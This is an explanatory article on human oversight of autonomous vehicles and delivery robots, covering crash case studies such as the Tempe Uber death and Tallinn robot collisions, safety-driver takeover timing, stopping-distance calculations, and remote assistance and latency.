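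Failing to detect a person on the ground is a more serious error. A 73-year-old woman in Arizona has sued Starship Technologies, a large maker of sidewalk robots, alleging that one of its robots knocked her down and kept ramming her as she tried to get up, according to TSN's *Робот спровоцировал ДТП и скрылся*, which relays a Futurism report. If the allegation is true, someone watching could have stopped the robot after the first contact.

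### Wrong predictions and maneuvers

A delivery vehicle may detect everything around it and still choose the wrong action. To cross a road, it has to predict where other vehicles will be over the next few seconds. If the prediction is wrong, the software may carry out a dangerous plan without detecting any fault, because every component is working.

This may be what happened in Tallinn on April 22, 2020. A bus was turning right while a delivery robot waited on the sidewalk. The bus driver told Rus.Postimees' *Невозможное возможно?* that when about a third of the bus had passed the corner, the robot set off and drove into it. The robot hit the right wheel and bounced aside. Nobody was hurt, and the robot continued its trip with scratches. According to the driver, the company's representative at first insisted that this could not happen, then accepted it after seeing the video.

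Rus.Postimees adds that these robots wait a long time before they treat a stopped car as stationary and start to cross, so drivers gain little by letting them go first. Two pedestrians would settle who goes first with a glance, but an interviewee in *Navigating the Last Mile* described a robot signalling with its lights that it wants to cross, then setting off a few seconds later at the same time as the driver.

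A remote assistant could help while the robot waits at the curb, because there is time to look at the video and approve a crossing, but could not help avoid a collision once the robot has entered the road. Stopping there may leave the robot in front of a car, so even a person with a stop button has to judge whether to use it.

Braking can be the wrong maneuver. On May 25, 2026, an hour after it began carrying paying passengers in Gothenburg, Sweden, a self-driving bus made by the Turkish company Karsan braked and a tram hit it from behind. Reuters' *Turkey's Karsan self-driving bus hit in Sweden on first day of service* (2026) quotes the transport organizer's account but gives no reason for the braking. If the bus braked for something that was not there, a supervisor would have had to override it before the tram arrived, but doing so would have been a mistake if the hazard was real.

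### The Tallinn collision and other misread signals

At about 6 pm on October 26, 2026, a delivery robot drove onto a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn against a red light. Estonia's public broadcaster, ERR, published an account from the city's bus company, Tallinna Linnatransport (TLT), in *Pakirobot põhjustas vigastatutega liiklusõnnetuse*. A bus driver saw the robot coming and braked sharply. Standing passengers fell, and up to nine were injured. The bus still hit the robot, which Starship operates for the delivery company Bolt.

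Starship's chief operating officer, Pepe Aaviksoo, gave several explanations in El Cronista's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene*. It was dark, and a lit billboard stood behind the traffic lights. From the robot's position, the pedestrian signal lined up with the vehicle signal, making them harder to tell apart. The robot's light sensor was also malfunctioning. Aaviksoo added that the lack of approaching vehicles may have influenced the robot's decision to cross.

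The crash combined a misread signal with a partial hardware fault. Neither seems to have made the robot call for help before it entered the road. In ERR's *Starship plaanib pakirobotite ohutuse parandamiseks tarkvaramuudatusi*, Aaviksoo said the robot contacted the back-office team after the incident. He said staff can take control for safety or to deal with a particular problem, but nobody monitors each robot at every moment. He considered constant monitoring of several thousand robots worldwide neither physically possible nor economically sustainable. ERR did not report whether anyone was watching this robot at the time.

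Even a remote driver who was watching would have had very little time to react. At 6 km/h, a robot crosses a 3.5-meter lane in about two seconds. One interviewee in the Haifa study said that some control rooms separate the observer, who can only watch, from the operator, who can act. If passing on a warning takes three seconds, the robot travels five meters in the meantime. In Tallinn, it was the bus driver who braked in time to protect the robot, and the braking made the passengers fall.

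The companies also disagree about what happened next. TLT said the robot fled. Aaviksoo told ERR that the back office had to move the robot off the road and that it then waited at the roadside. It was at the scene for about ten minutes. El Cronista reported that the ten minutes passed before the call to the support team, which would mean that help came much later.

Starship considered the situation settled because the bus had driven away and it saw no police or ambulances. But the injured people were inside the bus, where the robot's cameras were unlikely to show them. When the bus driver asked whether anyone needed an ambulance, nobody said yes, and a passenger complained to TLT about their health only later. Estonian rules require the person responsible for a robot to notify the emergency services if they can tell, for instance from the camera, that somebody has been hurt, but this is of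 little use when the injury is out of view.

In a similar but smaller incident in Chicago the previous fall, a man said he tripped over a Serve robot while trying to catch a bus and needed stitches. The Spokesman-Review reports that Serve told the press he had walked away with no visible marks, although it later processed a claim for him. A supervisor who relies on a robot's cameras may therefore miss an injury as well as the error that caused it.

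In its defense, Starship said that its robots had already crossed this junction successfully more than 4,000 times, according to dpa's *Lieferroboter baut Unfall mit Bus und fährt weiter* (2026). By the rule of three, 4,000 crossings without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate as high as one in 1,333. Starship may also have counted some unsafe crossings as successful. A robot that crossed on red when no traffic was coming would have arrived undamaged, and only someone who checked the recording against the signal would know.

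Rare errors also add up in a large fleet. Starship says it has made 11 million deliveries. If each had included one crossing with a failure rate of one in 4,000, there would have been 2,750 failures. The real number is probably much lower, since most junctions do not have a billboard behind misleadingly aligned signals. But a fault this rare could go unnoticed in a small trial and still occur regularly in a large service.

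A trial can involve a person without relying on the software to detect its own uncertainty. An interviewee told the Haifa researchers that some authorities forbid robots to cross roads autonomously, so an operator must take control at each crossing. The location triggers the request, even if the software has classified the signal with full confidence. A rule like this could have put a person in charge in Tallinn, though that person would still have had to read the light correctly. Staff would also have to handle thousands of routine crossings for each dangerous one. Avoiding known trouble spots would take less staff work, and Starship rerouted its robots away from this junction during its investigation, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*.

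Human directions are harder still, because a police officer's hand signal can override the traffic light. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) cites a system that recognized traffic controllers' gestures almost 97% of the time and took about 0.6 seconds to decide. It still misread about one signal in 33, in a test that used a standard set of gestures under controlled conditions. An officer improvising in smoke or heavy rain would be a harder test. If the vehicle stops because it can't interpret a gesture, a remote assistant can interpret it, but if the vehicle misreads "stop" as "go", only someone already watching can intervene.

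### Weather, maps and faults

A system can leave its operational design domain (ODD) while staying on the same street if the weather changes. Snow may cover the lane markings, or a wet sidewalk may freeze. Heavy rain is relatively easy to detect, and forecasts give a control room time to call vehicles back. A patch of ice, however, may go undetected until the wheels slip, when it is too late for a remote supervisor to act.

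Software can recognize dangerous weather and still stop a vehicle in a bad place. During a severe storm in Austin, several robotaxis pulled over as intended, but some partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp, and police officers had to move vehicles. A safety driver could have corrected the choice of stopping place within seconds.

Map errors occur because streets change faster than maps do. San Francisco, for example, publishes data on its accessible curb ramps, but such data is updated only about once a quarter, according to Tandon and colleagues, so a change would take about six weeks, on average, to appear. A skip left on a ramp for a weekend would never appear. The US Department of Transportation has a common data format for road works, but it helps only where local authorities publish their closures.

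The robot's estimate of its own position can also be wrong even when the map is correct. One interviewee in the Haifa study described narrow streets where tall buildings disrupted the GPS signal, and the company had to redesign its navigation to rely less on GPS. If the cameras show a wall where the map shows a sidewalk, the software can detect the conflict and stop. But a position error of a meter or two may put the robot at the edge of the road without producing such a conflict.

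Infrastructure can fail too. When a power cut hit San Francisco in December 2025, robotaxis stopped in the road and human drivers had to swerve around them. Remote assistants can help one car past a dark traffic light, but a citywide failure produces many requests at once.

Hardware faults range from a dead battery to a sensor that still works but gives poor readings. The software can easily detect that a camera has stopped sending pictures, but a slight misalignment is much harder to detect. Tandon and colleagues include a 2022 case in which San Francisco police pulled over a driverless car that was traveling at night without headlights. The car's own checks had either missed the problem or failed to act on it. A safety driver would probably have noticed it, while a remote monitor with night-vision cameras might not have.

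Network faults are different because they cut off the remote supervisor. One interviewee imagined several robots stuck at the same intersection because of a puddle. When their operators open the cameras, the video overloads the local network and remote operation fails for all of them. Each robot then has to handle the failure itself, and a field crew may need many minutes to reach it. A company that relies on remote staff as its safeguard needs another one for this case.

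### When a stopped vehicle is the hazard

The usual response to all these faults is to stop the vehicle. Tandon and colleagues argue that a vehicle can reach its minimal risk condition and still create a new danger. They collected 11 publicly documented entries and sorted them by whether the weakness lay in perception, planning or control. The collection includes robotaxis that blocked buses, streetcars and emergency vehicles. In 2026, a robotaxi stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting in Austin and obstructed an ambulance crew.

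One of the 11 entries concerns a delivery robot that hesitated while crossing a road in Hollywood in 2025 and blocked a fire truck on its way to an emergency. Slowing down was a cautious response to an uncertain situation, but it delayed the fire crew. A person walking beside the robot could have dragged it clear, but a remote assistant would first have had to receive a request, look at the scene and find a path.

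Tandon and colleagues' argument is persuasive, but their evidence is not enough to establish how often safe stops go wrong. Five of the entries come from a single hearing in the California State Assembly, and there is no count of the stops that prevented crashes. Some entries do not describe a harmful stop. One car drove away from police officers, and others drove through emergency scenes and into downed wires. Tandon and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is small. Their division into perception, planning and control is also an outside judgment, since press reports and public testimony rarely include the vehicles' internal data.

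They also misleadingly blame a sudden stop for worsening the injuries of a pedestrian trapped under a robotaxi in San Francisco. In October 2023 a human driver hit the woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, but then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 meters). Staying put would have been safer. A rule that vehicles should always clear the lane could therefore cause injuries, so somebody has to know what is underneath the vehicle before it moves.

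Railroad tracks are a clearer case, since a train cannot swerve and may need a kilometer or more to stop. In January 2026 a train hit a delivery robot in Miami. A robot that stops on the rails must be moved before the next train arrives. A remote driver can move it if the motors and the connection still work. Otherwise someone has to carry it away, which is dangerous for a passer-by, and a field crew may take too long.

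A robot can also stop where a wheelchair user needs to pass. In a 2019 essay for CityLab, Emily Ackerman, then a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh, described crossing a busy avenue in her wheelchair and finding a Starship robot standing on the curb ramp at the far side. It blocked her way onto the sidewalk, and the traffic light changed while she was still in the road. The university paused the trial.

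Sidewalk design brings delivery robots and wheelchair users into conflict because both need the curb ramp to cross, and a cautious robot waits there longer. By its own standard, the robot is behaving well, since it has stopped short of the traffic to yield. Unless its software recognizes that somebody needs the ramp, nothing triggers a request to the supervisor. A wheelchair user in the road has only seconds before traffic moves, so she can't be expected to call a support number. It would be better for the robot to wait beside the ramp, or to back away when anyone approaches.

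### Tampering and failed handovers

People interfere with robots for fun, out of anger or to steal the food. Interviewees in the Haifa study mentioned people putting traffic cones in a robot's path, pushing robots over, and covering one with a bucket to block its sensors. Chicago's records list three Serve robots flipped in December 2025, one during a delivery, and a Coco robot recovered from a canal in July 2025.

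Most tampering is easy to detect. A tilt sensor registers that the robot has tipped over, and a covered camera sends a black picture. A remote operator can use the loudspeaker to ask people to move or to ask a passer-by to set the robot upright, but cannot uncover the camera or lift the robot. If nobody nearby will help, a field crew has to come, and the robot may block the sidewalk until they arrive.

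The last kind of failure comes from the supervisor. A supervisor who takes control needs to know where the vehicle is, what is around it and what it was about to do. "Just because I've gained control of the device doesn't mean I understand the situation", one interviewee said. In Helsinki, an operator took manual control of a self-driving shuttle to pass a garbage truck and scratched a parked car. In The Baltic Times' *Autonomous bus created in Estonia involved in minor collision in Finland*, the shuttle's maker, Auve Tech, called this a human error by an experienced operator.

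A second supervisor does not always help. In Tallinn, a remote driver for the company Bliq stopped a taxi at a red light, then drove on through the intersection and collided with a vehicle in the bus lane, whose driver could not see the taxi behind other traffic. Bliq said its equipment was working normally, according to bne IntelliNews' *Estonia's first remote taxi crash highlights legal grey areas*. Estonia also requires a safety driver inside every remotely driven taxi. Self-monitoring software would have found no fault, because the mistake was the remote driver's, and the safety driver would have had to recognize it and brake before the taxi reached the bus lane.

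## How an onboard supervisor takes over, and why takeovers fail

A safety driver with a foot over the brake can still be too late. Suppose a grocery van is driving itself along a residential street at 25 km/h when a pedestrian steps out, and the software misses them. Before the van is safe again, the safety driver has to:

1. watch the right part of the road;
2. notice the pedestrian;
3. judge that the van will not stop by itself;
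4. reach the brake pedal or the steering wheel;
5. brake or steer hard enough, and in the right direction;
6. stabilize the van, which means keeping it under control until it stops or the software can safely drive again.

An ordinary driver hardly needs the third step, because nobody else is going to brake. A safety driver who braked for every pedestrian would make the trial pointless, so they have to give the van a chance to slow down, and it gets closer to the pedestrian while they wait. Suppose the software normally brakes at a comfortable 3 m/s², which takes about 8 meters from 25 km/h. Until the van is 8 meters from the pedestrian, the safety driver cannot tell from its speed whether it is about to brake or has failed to detect them. An emergency stop at 5 m/s² takes about 5 meters. That leaves 3 meters, or roughly half a second, to realize that the van is not braking and press the pedal,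 which few people could do.

Experienced safety drivers tend to take over early. Chu and others found this in interviews with 26 of them, in a study published in 2023 and summarized in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The drivers also steered and braked in anticipation and relied heavily on what colleagues had told them informally, because the software was defective and its behavior hard to predict. Early takeovers are safer, but the developer then has to work out, usually in simulation, whether the vehicle would have handled the situation on its own.

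The last two steps can go wrong even when the first four go well. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), its report on the death in Tempe, also lists Uber's earlier incidents, including one in which a safety driver took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle and steered into a parked car.

### Stopping distance

The distance a vehicle covers between the moment a hazard appears and a complete stop is

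d = v·t + v²/(2a)

where d is the stopping distance in meters, v is the speed in meters per second when the hazard appears, t is the time in seconds before the brakes take effect, and a is the deceleration in meters per second squared. The first term is the distance covered at full speed while the safety driver notices, judges and reaches for the pedal. The second is the braking distance.

The van is moving at 25 km/h, or 6.9 m/s. With t = 1.5 s and a = 5 m/s², it travels 10.4 meters before it starts to brake and 4.8 meters while braking, or about 15 meters in all. A loaded truck at 65 mph is moving at 29.1 m/s. With t = 1.5 s and a = 4 m/s², it needs 43.6 meters plus 105.5 meters, or about 149 meters.

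The reaction time t and the deceleration a are both assumptions. A reaction time of 1.5 seconds suits someone who is already watching the road with a foot near the pedal. The deceleration depends on the tires, the load and the road surface.

Reaction time accounts for two-thirds of the van's stopping distance but less than a third of the truck's. An attentive driver can therefore make a slow van very safe, but even a perfect driver needs more than 100 meters to stop the truck. Distraction still lengthens the truck's stopping distance more, by 29 meters for each extra second, compared with 7 for the van.

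A reaction time of 1.5 seconds may also be optimistic. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* cites an average of about 2.72 seconds between a warning and the driver taking control. With that reaction time, the van needs 24 meters and the truck 185. For a remote driver, t also includes the network delay.

A late takeover is still worth making. If the truck driver needs 149 meters to stop and has only 120, the truck hits the obstacle at about 34 mph (55 km/h) instead of 65 mph, with just over a quarter of the energy it would have had at full speed.

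Warnings help only if they come early enough. The same research on takeover safety included road tests of two cars that steered themselves into situations beyond their limits. One car warned its driver an average of 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. Simulator experiments usually give drivers more time. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) gave them seven seconds, and *Highly automated driving* gave them eight. Those times suit a Level 3 system's requests to intervene, but a system that fails to detect a pedestrian makes no request.

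### Why better software is harder to watch

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth found that radar operators, who had to spot occasional faint signals on a screen, missed more of them as time passed. *Underload on the Road*, a study of partially automated driving, reports from later research that most of this decline happens in the first 15 minutes and that performance then levels off for the next 30 to 90 minutes. The decline is more likely when the task demands little and the events are rare, as is true for a safety driver whenever the software is working well.

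*The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* describes tired watchers as prone to distraction and drowsiness, and likely to turn to tasks unrelated to driving.

Trust in the automation, though often reasonable, makes the problem worse. Somebody who has seen a van stop for a thousand pedestrians has good grounds to expect it to stop for the next one. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), a simulator study, found that greater trust in the automation was associated with less attention to monitoring it. The NTSB cites older research from aviation and industrial control, which found that people are worse at detecting failures when a system rarely fails.

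Safety drivers also get less practice at real takeovers as the software improves. A driver who takes over ten times a day stays practiced at judging the software and reaching the controls. A new version might need help only once a month, and the errors that remain may be stranger than the old ones.

An improvement in the software can therefore make less difference to safety than it seems. Suppose the software makes one dangerous error every 1,000 km and the safety driver misses 5% of them, so that one error goes uncaught every 20,000 km. If the next version makes an error only every 10,000 km, but the driver has relaxed and now misses half of them, the rate of uncaught errors stays the same, while a company that counts only its software's errors would report a tenfold improvement. These numbers are invented, and attention may not fall so far.

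Safety drivers are still useful. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents with its test cars in autonomous mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. That is a fairly good record for immature software, and the safety drivers presumably deserve some of the credit, though we can't tell how much from a list of crashes.

### Experiments with silent failures

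Two simulator studies from 2026 tested drivers on failures that came without a warning.

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 24 drivers in a virtual-reality simulator. The car's speed was fixed at 50 km/h, and the drivers could steer but not brake. In each of eight automated runs, they overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road, and at some point the automation steered toward a motorcyclist it had supposedly failed to detect. The car would hit the motorcycle unless the driver intervened.

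In half of these runs, the driver and the automation applied force to the steering wheel at the same time. In the other half, a light turn of the wheel gave the driver full control, and the automation gradually returned after the driver had relaxed for more than a second. The more the two forces conflicted, the less the drivers felt that the car understood their intentions. Drivers also complained when the automation resisted them. This matters for the fifth and sixth steps of a safety driver's takeover, because a wheel that pushes back, or software that resumes too soon, could spoil a takeover that began in time.

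Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, studied the earlier steps by giving 48 drivers six silent failures each, including a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car and another crossing against a red light. Some drivers had an ordinary view. Others saw colored boxes around the objects the system had detected, a green line showing its planned path for the next three to five seconds, or both. When the system missed a pedestrian, no box appeared around that person, or the green line ran straight through that person.

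The boxes did most to improve drivers' awareness of the situation, which seemed to explain the better takeovers. The green line did more to increase trust, but trust can also lead drivers to monitor the van less closely. The idea is promising for the third step, since a missing box around a pedestrian can alert the driver before the van fails to brake. But drivers can easily overlook a missing box, and the study tested four displays by day and by night with only about six drivers for each combination.

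Neither study shows much about how people supervise over a long shift. Drivers in the motorcycle study knew that the automation might cause a collision, and it put them on course for one in every automated run, each of which lasted less than two minutes. Their nine experimental runs took about 14 minutes in total, less time than vigilance usually takes to decline. George and colleagues treat their findings as preliminary, partly because all the participants were aged 23 to 36 and came from one university's community. Such experiments show how people take over when they are alert and expecting trouble, but a safety driver may go weeks without encountering any.

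### The death in Tempe

In March 2018, Uber's self-driving unit was testing modified Volvo XC90s on an 11.2-mile (18 km) loop in Tempe, Arizona. At 9:58 pm on March 18, one of them struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road away from any crosswalk. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes. NTSB investigators reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and a camera facing the safety driver.

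| Seconds before impact | Speed | What the software did | What the safety driver did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 44 mph | Had not yet detected Herzberg | Looked down toward the center console |
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Detected her by radar and labeled her a vehicle | Kept looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Switched between "vehicle" and "other"; predicted that she would stay put or move along the next lane | Kept looking down |
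| 2.6 | 45 mph | Labeled her a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Kept looking down |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Labeled her "other", partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around her | Kept looking down |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Recognized an imminent collision; began to suppress braking | Looked up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Ended the suppression, sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Was looking at the road |
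| 0.02 | 39 mph | Disengaged | Began to steer left |

She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software detected Herzberg early enough to stop but never correctly predicted her path. Whenever it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it kept treating her as a new object. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber did train its drivers for jaywalkers, using motorized dummies on a closed course. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

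Uber had defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or a very abrupt change in braking. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second because the company worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard or find another path, and gave the safety driver time to take over, but the car did not alert the driver when the pause began. After the pause, the software could brake hard only if that would prevent the collision. Hard braking could no longer prevent this one, so the software did not use it even to reduce the force of the impact.

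The Volvo's own emergency braking was also off. Uber disabled it during automated driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the car's brake module could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its system switched on. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, which makes the result look better, but a closed-course test by the British research center Thatcham Research also found that the standard car would have avoided the collision or slowed considerably.

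That left the safety driver, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down toward the center console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, including 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. On the first loop, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its records showed no such activity.

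The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. The stopping-distance formula gives a similar result. The car was 74 meters from the point of impact as it left a curve, and it needed about 21 meters to stop from 44 mph at the 9 m/s² deceleration that Tempe police measured. That left 53 meters, or 2.7 seconds at that speed, for the driver to react. The driver looked up about one second before impact, when even instant full braking would not quite have stopped the car in time.

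A few months earlier, the driver in Tempe would have had a second person in the car. Uber had used two people per vehicle, one in the driver's seat and one beside them who recorded unusual events on a laptop. In September and October 2017, after installing a tablet that made the recording simpler, the company gave both jobs to the driver. Uber called this an operational decision that let it put more cars on the road. Fortune (2019) notes that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people. The driver in Tempe had begun her training as the second person.

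The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight among the contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. It also called the driver's long distraction a typical effect of complacency about automation, which is only partly convincing. Complacency may explain why the phone seemed harmless, but the driver chose to stream a show for the whole trip, and that is a different problem from attention that fades despite an effort to concentrate. It is also much easier to detect with a camera.

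### What Uber and the industry changed

Uber suspended its road tests the next day and resumed them nine months later, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh with a top speed of 25 mph instead of 45. Of Uber's changes, the lower speed has the strongest case because its benefit doesn't depend on a theory of human attention. With t = 1.5 s and a = 5 m/s², it cuts the stopping distance from 71 meters to 29. Uber also ended the one-second suppression and kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on, so the software no longer left every emergency to the driver. The other changes concerned the people in the car.

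Training was an obvious place to start, although the Tempe driver had already completed a three-week program and 73 automated trips around the route, and had received an award for her performance. Uber's new program included at least 30 hours of instruction, with more on distraction, fatigue and communication between crew members. In November 2019, AVSC (2019) published voluntary industry guidance on how to select, train and periodically re-evaluate test drivers. It suggested a minimum of three years' driving experience, according to FenderBender's *Safety Group Notes Need for Human Oversight with AVs* (2019). SAE (2020) then added this guidance to J3018, its recommended practice for road tests.

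Outside auditors can check whether a company follows such guidance. AVSC reported in December 2021 that the certification company TÜV SÜD had audited how the developer Argo AI selected, trained and oversaw its test drivers. Such an audit can show that the procedures exist and that staff use them, but finding out whether drivers trained this way catch more errors would require comparing them with other drivers. Training probably helps most with the later steps of a takeover, such as braking firmly and keeping the vehicle under control, because drivers can rehearse those steps but not the surprise of having to take over after weeks without incident.

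Before the Tempe crash, Uber allowed up to 10 hours of driving and required a break after 4.5. Afterward it limited time in the driver's seat to 4 hours per shift, with a compulsory break after 2. Shorter shifts should reduce fatigue, but the Tempe driver had been driving for only about 45 minutes, and investigators found no sign of fatigue. If vigilance falls mostly in the first quarter of an hour, a break after two hours comes much too late to prevent the decline. Delivery vans may have an advantage over trucks on long highway runs, because a van that stops every ten minutes to unload gives its safety driver frequent breaks from watching.

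Uber had cameras facing its drivers before the crash but seldom reviewed the recordings. It still caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, and dismissed nine of them. The true number of violators was probably higher, because supervisors usually checked the recordings only after someone had reported a problem. The replacement system monitors the driver's gaze during the drive, sounds a chime when they look away for several seconds, and sends a report to a supervisor.

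Gaze monitoring would very likely have caught the Tempe driver, who had been taking long glances away from the road well before the fatal one. It is less useful against a single lapse. If the chime sounds after three seconds, a car at 45 mph has already traveled 60 meters. A camera also can't detect whether a person facing the road is thinking about it. Gaze monitoring is still better than checking for hands on the wheel. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* describes interviews that Nordhoff and others conducted with 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance systems, who said this check was easy to get around.

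Uber also went back to two people per car. The driver now only watches and takes over, while the person in the passenger seat records events and also watches for hazards. Their lapses are likely to coincide, since they sit through the same dull hour, may talk to each other, and can each assume that the other is watching. So if each misses one hazard in ten, both will probably miss more than the one in a hundred expected if their lapses were unrelated. The passenger also has to warn the driver, which takes time. The larger benefit may be that few people would stream a television show with a colleague sitting beside them.

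The NTSB concluded that the second person and the live gaze monitoring "begins to address" Uber's poor oversight. This modest wording is appropriate because the conclusion rests on a detailed reconstruction of one crash, which can show that a safeguard was missing but not how many crashes it would prevent elsewhere.

### Observers without a wheel or pedals

In a vehicle without a driver's seat, the person on board may have only a stop button or no controls at all. Tesla's robotaxis in Austin carried human monitors in the passenger seat before the company began withdrawing the monitors.

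An observer with a stop button still goes through the first four steps of a takeover, then presses the button instead of steering or braking. If the button applies the brakes fully at 5 m/s², the van at 25 km/h stops in the same 15 meters as before. If it brakes gently at 2 m/s², the van needs about 22 meters. A button that works through the driving software may fail when that software freezes, so an independent circuit to the brakes is safer.

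A button that switches off the automation may not stop the vehicle. The red knob in Uber's test cars disengaged the system and returned control to the person in the driver's seat. In a vehicle without pedals, the same design would leave nobody driving.

Even a good stop button can only stop the vehicle. The supervisor cannot use it to steer around a cyclist, and stopping on a railroad crossing is itself dangerous. These limits matter less at low speed and away from traffic, the only conditions in which Britain's 2023 code accepts a stop control alone.

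An observer who has no controls, not even a stop button, cannot prevent a collision that is two seconds away. They can shout to a pedestrian if a window is open, but they can't slow the vehicle, so a company is wrong to count them as protection against pedestrians the vehicle fails to detect. They can catch problems that take minutes to develop, such as a door that has not closed, smoke from the battery, a flooded street ahead, or a sensor covered in mud. They can also call the control room and help somebody who has been hurt.

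Someone walking beside a sidewalk robot has no controls either, but is better placed to intervene because the robot, unlike a van, is light and slow enough to grab and turn by hand.

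## How remote assistance and remote driving work, and where they fail

A remote supervisor may be in another city or on another continent. Everything they know about the vehicle comes from its sensors over a mobile network, which also carries their advice or steering commands back. A remote assistant usually deals with a vehicle that has already stopped, so they have time to look around. A remote driver has much the same job as a safety driver, but sees a delayed picture and cannot feel how the vehicle is moving.

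### One request for assistance

Suppose the grocery van comes up behind a truck that has stopped in its lane with its hazard lights flashing. If the truck is unloading, the van should go around it. If the truck is at the back of a line of traffic, the van should wait. Companies handle such requests in different ways, but a typical one goes like this:

1. The van stops a few meters behind the truck because its software cannot determine whether the truck is parked.
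2. The van sends a question to the control room, together with live video and the objects its software has detected.
3. An assistant who is free opens the request. They may never have seen this van or this street before.
4. The assistant watches the video and answers that the truck is parked, or draws a path around it.
5. The van's software checks the answer against its current sensor data. If a car is coming the other way, the van waits. If the path runs over a curb, the software rejects it.
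6. Once the software accepts the answer, it plans the maneuver and drives around the truck. If it rejects the answer, the van stays where it is, and the assistant tries something else or sends a field crew.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes the company's own arrangement in similar terms. Waymo's assistants respond to requests from the driving system rather than watching any car continuously, and the system can use or reject their advice.

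The ADS steers and brakes throughout, so it remains responsible for avoiding a collision. The assistant is responsible only for the answer. If the assistant wrongly reports that the truck is parked, the van may pull out unnecessarily, but it should still yield to an oncoming cyclist. When the van is outside its operational design domain (ODD), Shi and colleagues want the assistant to keep watching as well.

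### One remote-driving session

Farther along the route, road works have closed the van's lane, and its software cannot plan a way through the cones. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, use a construction site as their example too. In their version the vehicle reaches the site, calls a remote operator, passes through with the operator's help and then continues alone. If the operator drives the van instead of advising it, the session might run as follows:

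1. The van stops before the cones and requests a remote driver.
2. The remote driver opens the video, checks the connection and works out what is around the van, which stays still in the meantime.
3. The remote driver takes control, and the van confirms the transfer. The steering wheel and pedals at the desk now operate the van.
4. The remote driver steers slowly between the cones, watching for workers.
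5. Beyond the road works, the remote driver stops the van in a place where the ADS can drive.
6. The ADS checks its sensors and its surroundings, then takes control back. Only after that does the remote driver disconnect.

The ADS is responsible for avoiding a collision until the third step and again after the sixth, and the remote driver is responsible in between. The van may still have automatic emergency braking, but a remote driver who relies on it is trusting software at a site the ADS could not handle.

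Making both handovers at a standstill takes time, and the van may block a lane while it waits. But it prevents the van from moving with neither the remote driver nor the ADS in control. It also gives the remote driver time to understand the scene, which they would not have if they took over while the van was rolling toward the cones.

### Latency

Several short delays add up to the latency a remote driver experiences. The camera records a picture, and a computer in the van compresses it. The network carries the picture to the control room, where another computer decompresses and displays it. When the remote driver presses the brake, the command travels back over the network, and the brakes take a moment to respond. The driver's reaction time adds to this latency, but a safety driver in the cab has that delay too.

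Video contains far more data than a steering command, so sending video from the vehicle to the remote operator tends to take longer than sending a command back. The robotaxi company Motional reported a delay of 300 milliseconds from vehicle to operator and 80 milliseconds from operator to vehicle, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The total is 380 milliseconds, not including the operator's reaction time.

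The distance a vehicle covers during the delay is its speed multiplied by the latency. For a delay of 300 milliseconds:

| Speed | Speed in meters per second | Distance covered in 300 ms |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mph (16 km/h) | 4.5 | 1.3 meters |
| 25 km/h (16 mph) | 6.9 | 2.1 meters |
| 65 mph (105 km/h) | 29.1 | 8.7 meters |

This distance is added to the stopping distance for a driver on board. The van that stops in about 15 meters with an attentive safety driver needs about 17 meters with an equally attentive remote driver, and the truck needs 158 meters instead of 149. These increases are small compared with the effect of a moment's distraction.

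Delay can make a remote driver oversteer. A driver who sees the van drifting left steers right, but the picture does not change at once, so they may steer further right and then have to correct the other way. People can learn to allow for a constant delay by making small movements and waiting, but this is harder to learn when the delay varies.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites 2019 research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It adds that no research or federal standard has set a limit for remote assistance. A limit would be hard to choose because the assistant's thinking time is usually much longer than the network delay. If the assistant takes five seconds to decide that a truck is parked, the truck may drive off in the meantime, and cutting the network delay by 0.2 seconds would hardly help. A better protection is for the van's software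 to check the assistant's answer against the current scene when it arrives.

### When the link drops

A van can detect a lost connection only by the absence of usable messages, so the developer has to decide how long it should wait before reacting. At 25 km/h, a van that waits half a second travels 3.5 meters with nobody steering, but one that waits much less stops at every brief interruption.

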